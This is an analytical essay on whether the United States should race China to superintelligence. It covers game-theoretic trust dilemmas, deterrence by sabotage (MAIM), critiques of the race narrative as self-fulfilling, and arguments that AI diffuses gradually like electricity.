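If the United States won the race and its engineers kept control of the system, the few people in charge could still use it to seize power at home. One safeguard would be an AI that refuses illegal orders, as a good soldier should. But somebody would have to decide which orders are illegal, who may change the rules, and how courts could enforce them against the system's owners. Katzke and Futerman point out that these are questions of law and political philosophy as well as engineering, and that a fast, secret project leaves little time for public debate. They suspect that no institution could reliably restrain anyone with that much power. If so, a race meant to defend democracy could at best produce a benevolent despot.

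### A trust dilemma

Advocates can reply that racing is dangerous but unavoidable, because the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. Aschenbrenner assumes this when he argues against a treaty, since he expects each government to be tempted to cheat.

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a trust dilemma instead. Each would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, so neither gains by cheating while the other holds back. But each will race if it expects the other to, so the two governments' problem is to convince each other that they will hold back.

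Which game they are in depends on how dangerous a race is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that for the United States winning is worth 10, losing control of the AI is worth −20, and joint restraint is worth 5. If China holds back and the United States races, the United States either loses control, with probability *p*, or wins. Racing is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*, which is less than the value of joint restraint if *p* is more than one in six.

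To see what happens if China races, suppose also that a Chinese victory costs the United States 10, that two racers are equally likely to win, and that *p* is one in four whoever builds the AI. The values to the United States are then:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 5 | −12.5 |
| United States races | 2.5 | −5 |

If China holds back, the United States should too. If China races, racing is bad for the United States but holding back is worse, because the AI is just as likely to escape control and China wins if it doesn't. China faces the same choice, so this is a trust dilemma. If *p* were only one in ten, racing against a restrained China would be worth 7 instead of 2.5. That is more than the 5 from joint restraint, so the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

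Katzke and Futerman write that any non-negligible chance of disaster is enough for both countries to prefer restraint. That is too strong, since a 10% chance is hardly negligible but is not enough in this example. But they also count war and the collapse of democracy as disasters. If each of the three disasters had a 6% chance and meant a loss of 20, the combined risk would just pass one in six.

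How much a country needs to trust the other also depends on the numbers. Katzke and Futerman's own illustration gives each country 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine. This is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. In the table above, a country would need to be more than 75% confident that the other will hold back. If *p* were one in two, 33% would be enough.

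They also think attempts to build superintelligence would be easier to inspect than most weapons programmes. Arms treaties are rare partly because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets. Building superintelligence would probably require enormous data centres, which satellites can see and inspectors could check without access to the rest of a country's economy or armed forces.

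However, leaders act on the payoffs they expect. A president who puts the chance of losing control at 1% will want to race even if the true figure is 50%. Optimism in one government can be enough to start a race, because the other may race in response even if it understands the danger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals would attack a project that was about to give one country dominance, the threat of attack could perhaps prevent the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and liken it to nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance, and they want governments to make this threat clear and orderly enough that nobody tries.

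The response would escalate, perhaps from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres, and finally to threatening targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger could be thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of destroying a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They think sabotage is feasible because large data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links.

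Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can see nuclear missiles coming, but a rival might hide its data centres or spread a project across many sites. Even if the buildings were visible, foreign spies would struggle to judge how capable the AI inside them was. MIRI, a research institute that would rather stop advanced AI development much earlier, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

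Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would give countries a reason to accept inspections. MIRI had already objected that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something until it can detect it, and it would need the inspections to detect it. The objection is strongest when a state starts with no information. The United States and China already spy on each other, so each could make threats based on what its spies can find and use them to press for more information.

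The trigger is also hard to define. AI takes over research gradually, so a country could move towards full automation in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that waiting until research is fully automated may be too late, because some people think superintelligence could follow too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections expect that transition to take months to years. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have said that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat. Under MAIM, small attacks could show a rival that it was nearing the threshold.

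That reply applies better to a cautious rival than to a determined one. The Americans in this scenario might speed up after a minor cyberattack, taking it as proof that China was trying to win.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the point about cyberattacks counts against MAIM. If the United States might respond to a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American data centre, and it might prefer to risk American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the danger of escalation comes from the race and would exist with or without their proposal. They are right that an unplanned attack would probably be worse than a step on an escalation ladder that both sides understood. But a government that has publicly promised to attack may find it harder to back down, so the proposal could add to the danger.

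Sabotage also might not do enough damage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only 11% of those it could have hit. Its essay also cites tabletop exercises, some based on *AI 2027*, in which teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, slowing both sides without stopping either. Developers can restart a training run from a saved copy, and a country that thinks it is competing for control of the world will put up with a lot of delay. Stronger deterrence would have to threaten things besides AI projects, which would make war more likely.

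Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have raised a related problem. If the penalty for racing is losing the project, a country that gives up the project voluntarily loses almost as much, so it might as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still help by forcing the racer to spend time and money on protection. If the racer did so while refusing to negotiate, it would give other states good evidence of its intentions.

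Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives rough odds that MAIM would work. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more dismissive and treats MAIM as an example of hype about military AI among technologists.

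MAIM also complicates laboratory security, because it works only if each side's projects stay open to spying and attack. Delaney therefore suggests that its supporters should not want American laboratories to adopt the strictest protection. Aschenbrenner does want them to adopt it, and he has a point, because China may also be able to steal a finished model from a data centre it can sabotage.

### If the rival races anyway

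Advocates of racing can accept most of this and still ask what the United States should do if China won't hold back. In the table above, if China races, the United States gets −5 by racing and −12.5 by holding back. Katzke and Futerman give a similar example themselves, in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they think Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose any bid for dominance, also expect rivals to break a voluntary moratorium. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that the same thinking will lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

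This answer is strong, but it assumes that a second racer adds little to the danger. In the invented example, racing is better for the United States unless competition raises the chance of losing control from 25% to more than 62.5%. The threshold is that high because losing control counts as only twice as bad as a Chinese victory. But Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the risk that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. If losing control means extinction, and extinction is 100 times as bad as a Chinese victory, the United States should hold back even if racing adds only one percentage point to the risk.

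A Chinese adviser who expects the United States to race can give the same answer, using the same table to recommend racing. Each country can then cite the other's programme as proof that it had no choice. The case for racing as a reply therefore depends on step 6 of the argument, and Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing yet.

Even a country that decides to race can make the race less dangerous by sharing what it learns about controlling AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that no government wants its rival to lose control, and that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the example, cutting the chance of losing control from one in four to one in ten would improve the result of a two-way race from −5 to −2. But the lower risk would also turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, because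 racing against a restrained rival would again look worth the risk. An agreement that relied on both governments' fear of the technology would then need stricter inspections to survive.

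## The case that the race story is false and could make itself true

The race story is the public account in which the United States and China are racing to superintelligence and the winner gains lasting dominance. Racing in response to China makes sense only if China is racing. Some critics think that it isn't, and that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

The Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early version of this criticism in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They wrote it in late 2017, a few months after China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. They accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes, such as China's new goals and companies' competition for a small pool of talented researchers. But they thought the talk could do harm of its own, on top of the harm from an actual race and from somebody winning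 it.

Talk of a race can do damage even if nobody is racing. People who believe they are in a winner-takes-all contest have little patience for a slow public debate about what AI should be for, and fear makes it easier to dismiss anyone who asks for one. The talk may also start a real race, in which governments or companies are more likely to cut corners on safety and come into conflict, whoever ends up ahead. If one side wins, it may hold power that nobody else can check, even if it took every precaution along the way. Requiring all developers to test their systems could therefore make a race safer without reducing the danger of one side winning.

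Thilo Hagendorff drew on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), warning that people who believe in a race may treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them. He also thought an AI race had already begun in practice, so a person can accept their claims about harm without thinking the race story is false.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI in other ways, for example as a shared priority for the good of the world, or as a technology that countries must cooperate on because it will run safety-critical systems. Carmakers everywhere would gain from pooling data on accidents involving self-driving cars. In an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, who were special envoys for the Paris AI summit, similarly call for policy that focuses on real-world outcomes and public benefit. Countries could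 fairly easily agree on projects such as pooling crash data, because nobody can use that data to dominate a rival. They would find it much harder to share methods for automating AI research.

### The argument of *The Most Dangerous Fiction*

Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2026), edited by Rangeley and Fairfax. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that China isn't trying. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does see a race to AGI, but between companies, most of them American.

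By "fiction" he means the account of China's aims, not the technology. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He could therefore accept much of steps 1 to 5 of the argument for racing and still reject step 6, the claim about China.

Other writers doubt that winning the race would matter much, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is racing. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the race "more a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds" than a conflict whose outcome matters, arguing that AI innovations spread too quickly for a small lead to mean much. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) likewise argues that the contest is neither a race nor worth running.

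He also argues that many of the people who promote the story stand to gain from it, through investment, looser regulation or influence. In his view, presenting AI as too powerful for a rival to possess also pressures developers to be first, so they may skip precautions and lose the benefits they were racing for.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that people who support "winning" may want different things. Some want superintelligence and permanent dominance, while others want their country to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology and find the talk of superintelligence far-fetched. Both groups may support the same policies, so a foreign government would struggle to tell which goal it was facing. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had disagreed vastly about what nuclear weapons could destroy.

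His claim about who tells the story holds only in a narrow form. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds a sense of zero-sum technological competition in both Beijing and Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds people in both countries using the idea of an AI arms race to argue against regulation. Neither work shows that Chinese officials believe in a race to superintelligence, but both suggest that some would find the idea easy to accept.

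A story's origin also doesn't determine whether it is true. In 1939 and 1940, refugee physicists in America and Britain warned that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Germany did have a nuclear programme, though it never came close to a weapon.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

Critics often combine four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: the race story is false, it benefits the people who tell it, it crowds out other policy, and it will bring about the race it describes.

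To show that the story is false, critics need evidence about what China's government funds, whether it is gathering computing power under state control, and what it tells companies to build. A Chinese executive's wish to build AGI is weak evidence either way, because a company's ambition is not a national programme. American behaviour matters too. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. By that standard, the US government is not consistently racing either.

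*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and finds that China treats AI as infrastructure for society as a whole, while the United States treats it as a system to optimise in a market. This fits the critics' view, but a government that was secretly racing would be unlikely to say so in its regulations.

To show that the race story benefits the people who tell it, critics need to trace who promoted it and what they gained. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a subtler benefit, which is that large AI companies can come to seem too strategically important to be allowed to fail. But profiting from a claim does not make it false, and Transformer's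 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* accepts that some advocates sincerely believe the story and have legitimate concerns.

The claim about crowding out is harder to establish, because critics have to show that a particular measure would have succeeded without the belief in a race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Yet the same article quotes Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, on how Washington works: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, the race story might also help pass useful measures, such as better security at AI laboratories. Other subjects also compete for attention. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that talk of existential risk pushes aside present harms, including automated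 weapons and algorithmic surveillance. Those harms might not get more attention even if the race story disappeared.

To support the claim that the race story makes itself true, critics would have to show, from documents or from people who took part in the decision, that American officials' talk of a race changed what China decided. Evidence that China does more after such talk doesn't establish that the talk was the cause.

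The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a false story that benefited people who told it, but it is harder to say whether it made itself true. Many American politicians and air force officers said that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles. The air force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By late 1961, American intelligence put the Soviet force at no more than about 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy about 1,000 new missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more than the United States did. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to build missiles, including their humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

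### How a false belief could come true

The sociologist Robert Merton described the general mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, it fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He thought wars could start this way, when two nations believe that war is inevitable, answer each other's moves with "defensive" ones, and help to bring the war about through their preparations.

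Whether China races depends on what its leaders believe, so American talk of a race could help start one, much as a rumour can start a bank run. But whether superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance depends mostly on the technology, not on what people believe about it. If Axios is right that a lead in AI means little, the race story could still set off an expensive and dangerous race for an advantage that does not exist.

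The critics' causal path has five parts:

1. American officials say that the United States is racing China for dominance in AI.
2. The government acts on this belief, for example by limiting chip exports, paying for larger data centres or dropping safety rules.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States means to dominate them, that superintelligence is a decisive prize, or both.
4. They start a national programme to build it first.
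5. American officials take the programme as proof that China was racing all along.

If Chinese leaders infer hostile intent, they become less confident that the United States would ever hold back. In the earlier invented example of the trust dilemma, a country should hold back only if it is more than 75% confident that the other will. If American speeches lowered China's confidence from 80% to 70%, it should start racing, even though the technology had not changed. American promises or inspections might restore that confidence.

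If Chinese leaders infer that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage, they will value winning more. In the example, victory was worth 10 and the chance of losing control was one in four. If Chinese leaders came to value victory at more than about 13.3, they would prefer to race even if they were certain that the United States would hold back, so reassurance from Washington would do little to dissuade them.

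The critics' argument is strongest if Katzke and Futerman are right that the two countries start out in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would race whatever the other did, so speeches would make little difference.

Chinese leaders might also ignore the speeches and respond only to the chip limits. The race story would still have contributed to their response if it had persuaded Washington to impose the limits, or had led Beijing to see a military precaution as an attempt to hold back the whole country. But if Washington would have imposed the limits anyway, and Beijing would have interpreted them the same way, the story would have made no difference.

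American talk of a race may affect Chinese policy without directly changing the minds of China's leaders. In the summer of 2025, Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is thin evidence, but it suggests how American hawks could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists most likely to favour restraint. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also thinks the language of a race is changing how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries see the relationship, and adding to a cycle of mistrust.

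Merton noticed that false prophets tend to cite later events as proof that they were right from the start. American advocates could do this if China began racing in 2027. The critics could make a similar mistake by blaming American talk for a Chinese programme that China had been planning all along. The dates of China's decisions would help to show which had happened, and a programme that began before the American campaign would count heavily against the critics.

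Merton credited deposit insurance and other reforms with stopping bank runs by removing the reason to panic. He did not think telling people to be calm was a good way to stop a run. If the comparison holds, giving both governments a reliable way to check what the other is building would achieve more than asking American officials to choose their words more carefully.

### How AI becomes a security issue

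In the first two parts of the path, officials describe a threat and policy follows. Scholars of international relations call this process securitisation. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that no issue belongs to national security by nature. Somebody with authority has to present it as a threat to the survival of something people value and ask for emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The audience must then accept this, or the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

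The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made such a move in 2024 when it asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI with first claim on manufacturers' supplies. Applying the theory means examining what Congress and the public accepted as well as what hawks said, because alarming speeches do not always lead to emergency policy.

Wæver usually preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where officials have to defend their choices and accept delay. Critics of the race story similarly ask for public debate and normal regulation. But many people who fear losing control of AI also want governments to treat it as an emergency. Unlike the hawks, who see a threat to the United States or the free world, they see a threat to humanity.

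### Material causes of rivalry

Many scholars would say that the critics give too much weight to words. States have no higher authority to protect them, so they watch what their rivals are able to do. AI with military uses would worry Beijing even if no American official mentioned it. Rendall and colleagues doubt the race story, but they cite a tradition, going back to Thucydides, of treating shifts in power as a cause of war. In a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson treats the superpowers' AI race as a fact and describes both it and a second race, between perhaps five companies, as barely controlled.

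The critics can accept that the rivalry is real. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke call some competition over AI inevitable for now, but they object to the belief that China is racing to AGI and that the winner takes all. They think this belief closes off cooperation that China would welcome.

Material facts also need interpreting. The political scientist Alexander Wendt pointed out in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Britain is a friend. Chinese leaders who see an enormous American data centre must similarly judge, partly from what American officials say, whether its owner wants to sell software or help Washington dominate the world.

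This reply is strongest while nobody knows what superintelligence could do. If AI systems came close to running AI research by themselves, foreign governments would see that this was important whatever American officials said about it. Changing the story is therefore likely to do more good early than late.

### Real dangers and invented ones

Winston Churchill warned in the 1930s that Germany was rearming, and his warnings did not cause it to rearm. Advocates of racing can say the same of their warnings about China. Aschenbrenner has a particularly good defence, because he predicted only that China would race once its leaders took AGI seriously. Evidence that China is not racing today does not refute that prediction.

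Critics can reply that Churchill was describing aircraft and factories that already existed, whereas Aschenbrenner is predicting what China will do when it wakes up, and a widely read American call to win the race might help wake it. Both sides therefore need reasons for their views about whether China would make the effort if Americans talked differently, and what China is doing now can't settle that question.

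A cautious American government could watch China closely, but it would find it hard to prepare for a race while saying little about it in public. The president needs Congress to pay for the preparations, and it is hard to ask for very large sums without giving an explanation, which will reach Beijing too.

### Warnings that advertise the prize

People who oppose a race because superintelligence could kill everyone have a related problem. To explain the danger, they must say how powerful the technology would be, and military leaders may remember only that part. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be pursuing it. The letter helped start the American effort that built the bomb, and in 1945 Szilard petitioned against using it on Japanese cities.

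Something similar may have happened with AGI. Transformer reports that the Biden administration's thinking about AGI and lasting dominance appears to have come partly from research organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The article discloses that the foundation, now renamed, is Transformer's main funder.

The critics' best reply is that a warning about losing control makes victory less attractive. Suppose that in the earlier example a warning persuades a leader that the chance of losing control is one in two rather than one in four. The value of racing against a restrained rival falls from 2.5 to −5, and victory would have to be worth more than 30, up from 13.3, for racing to be better than joint restraint. A warning can therefore encourage restraint even if it also makes the technology sound more powerful. It also describes a danger both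 countries share, which gives them a reason to work together.

But a leader may accept only half of the message. If he believes that superintelligence could disarm a rival, and trusts his own engineers to control it, he will see a reason to hurry. Both governments will hear about the power of AI systems anyway, so critics who want to be understood in Beijing or Washington need concrete evidence that these systems escape control.

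## The case that AI competition is gradual and has no single winner

Some critics of the race doubt that there is anything to win. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Electricity transformed every industrial economy, but no country came to dominate the others by getting it first. Its benefits depended on diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across firms, services and the armed forces. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States and China will compete over it for decades, and neither will get so far ahead that the other can't catch up.

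### From invention to use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. They call this the median outcome, not a certainty. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

The argument separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

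Each stage has its own delays. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points out that a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A useful product has to be reliable as well as capable. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and legislatures may have to change their rules, which can take much longer. In September 2025, the two researchers' newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, published a guide to the argument that gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious cost.

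Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. American cities had power stations from the early 1880s, but factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The gains from steam had also been slow. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, six decades after James Watt patented his engine.

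A company can now give hundreds of millions of people a new model on the day it is ready, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a tool is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, which shows that a better product can also quickly remove a barrier to adoption.

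Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) maintain and develop their thesis in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They describe much knowledge work as a sandwich, in which people decide what to do, do it, and deliver the result. AI speeds up the middle layer, but they think better models alone will not overcome the obstacles in the other two.

They were also clearer about the argument's limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, which they wrote in May 2026, says that slow adoption protects nobody from attackers, who do not need to reorganise a company before using AI. They rely instead on defenders having good tools too. Programs that search for security flaws have been better than any human at parts of the job for years, and these programs became mainly defensive because anyone could use them. This is less reassuring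 about a race between states, because a government's hackers are also attackers, and a country with a much better model could keep it from the other side's defenders.

### Writing code and shipping software

Software is a good test of the theory, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that carry out a whole task alone. For developers who had adopted all of them, the estimated effects were:

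| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits thus led to only 30% more releases. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which.

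Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. For example, if code *C* and human effort *H* count equally in one stage of production and both start at 1, this elasticity implies that output is (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). If *H* stays at 1, raising *C* to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and even an unlimited supply of code increases it by only 26%.

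That ceiling depends on people continuing to do the rest of the work. If AI also doubled how much reviewers could get through, the ceiling would double, and if AI took over the reviewing, that stage might no longer impose a ceiling. There are already signs that AI's effect on releases is growing, since autocomplete alone raised them by about 10% and all the tools together raised them by about 30%.

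The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. AI companies write such software to train and test new models, so they could be speeding up their research considerably without releasing many more apps. The findings are therefore better evidence about AI's effect on the wider economy than about an intelligence explosion.

### Diffusion and the rise of Britain

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies similar reasoning to world power in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries rise by adopting a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, more widely than their rivals do. This differs from a common theory that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry and keeping the profits.

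Britain's Industrial Revolution is one of Ding's cases. British inventors built the first successful cotton-spinning machines in the 1760s and 1770s, and by 1830 cotton goods made up about half of British exports. If cotton was responsible for Britain's rise, the advantage should have come early, from British inventions, and mostly in textiles. Ding's theory predicts that it came later, from skill at adopting machinery across many industries.

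In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says the main cause of Britain's industrial lead was the "gradual, protracted diffusion of iron machine-making and mechanization" throughout the economy. In 1784 Henry Cort patented a way to make wrought iron with coal, which was cheaper than charcoal. Machine makers such as Henry Maudslay then built precise metal lathes and trained younger engineers, who set up their own firms. Trade associations helped connect engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. France also had fine inventors, including Joseph Marie Jacquard, whose loom wove patterns automatically, but Britain had more people who could build, repair and adapt machines.

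The timing supports Ding, since Crafts found that the gains from steam came late. Britain's attempts to keep its technology at home also fit Ding's theory. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater still left for America in 1789, after memorising the design of a spinning mill. Yet Britain stayed ahead industrially for decades, which suggests that foreigners could copy its designs more easily than its broad base of skills.

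Machinery is harder to separate from cotton. Cotton mills were among the machine makers' best customers, so the new industry helped to pay for the skills that Ding emphasises. Britain also had cheap coal, a strong navy and a large overseas trade. Ding asks only how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. He told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power.

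If Ding is right about AI, stealing the best model would help China less than Aschenbrenner fears, because China would still have to put the model to use across its economy. If an American company built the best model first, the United States would face the same task. Ding argued in The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. That would give it an advantage even if neither country ever won the race, although China has its own plan for adopting AI.

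### An uneven two-power world

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, expects neither country to win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he forecasts an "asymmetric" bipolarity in which each country leads in different parts of AI. American companies would keep selling the most advanced services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper systems around the world and put AI into factories, vehicles and robots.

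He bases this on where the two countries stood in January 2026. American companies controlled about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. But the best Chinese models were already nearly as good as the best American ones at everyday jobs such as translating documents, writing routine code or answering customers. A factory owner in Brazil might reasonably buy the cheaper system even if the other is better at advanced mathematics.

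Kahl's forecast holds only if a lead in one area doesn't bring a lead in the others. This is plausible as long as having a better chatbot doesn't help a company build cheap robots. But an AI that could do the work of the best robotics engineers might help whoever leads in AI models catch up in robotics. Kahl's forecast could therefore hold for several years and then fail.

### Leads that leak

In Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson criticise the idea of a race that America must win whatever the consequences. They want the United States to be ahead, but they see being ahead as an ordinary advantage, to weigh against what the country would give up to get it. The government already makes such judgements about medicines and cars, where it wants strong industries but still imposes safety rules.

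They also argue that leaders in AI can't keep their discoveries to themselves. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer before giving them. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

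Rivals can also train their models on the answers of a leader's model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies spread to rivals much more slowly. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, because making them depends partly on workers' skills and the factories are expensive to copy.

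Most of these examples involve products or methods that the leader had made public. If a company kept its best model for its own research, rivals could not query it through fake accounts and might not know what it could do. They would have to rely on spies or on hiring its staff. These examples of leakage are therefore better evidence about a commercial market than about a secret government project.

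Arbel and Tokson think recursive self-improvement would create a lasting lead only if growth were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns instead. If, for example, every tenfold increase in total research brings one equal step in capability, a leader with 25 years' worth of research is only about a tenth of a step ahead of a follower with 20. This five-year lead would not resemble the one the coalition had over Iraq. It would keep its full value if five years of research brought the same gains regardless of how much had come before.

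They concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", but argue against racing because of the danger of losing control. That is a good reason not to race, but it does not depend on AI being a normal technology.

### Selling chips or withholding them

Part of the Trump administration also thinks of winning as diffusion, but worldwide, so that America wins if other countries run their economies on American chips, models and software. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Sacks argues for selling chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on the same grounds.

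In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Kahl says the reasoning was that selling "good enough" chips would earn money for American companies and strengthen American standards without endangering the American lead. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips write software for them, and each sale takes business from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. If Washington blocks these sales, Huawei gains customers and experience, and may later compete with Nvidia in other countries.

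Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will see the same sale as giving a rival the scarcest input to AI development. Suppose sales moved five percentage points of the world's AI computing power from American to Chinese companies. On Kahl's figures, the American advantage would fall from 7 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1. Those chips could be running China's automated AI researchers if the decisive period is two years away. But if the competition lasts 30 years, the chips will be obsolete for most of it, and the customers gained by selling them may matter more.

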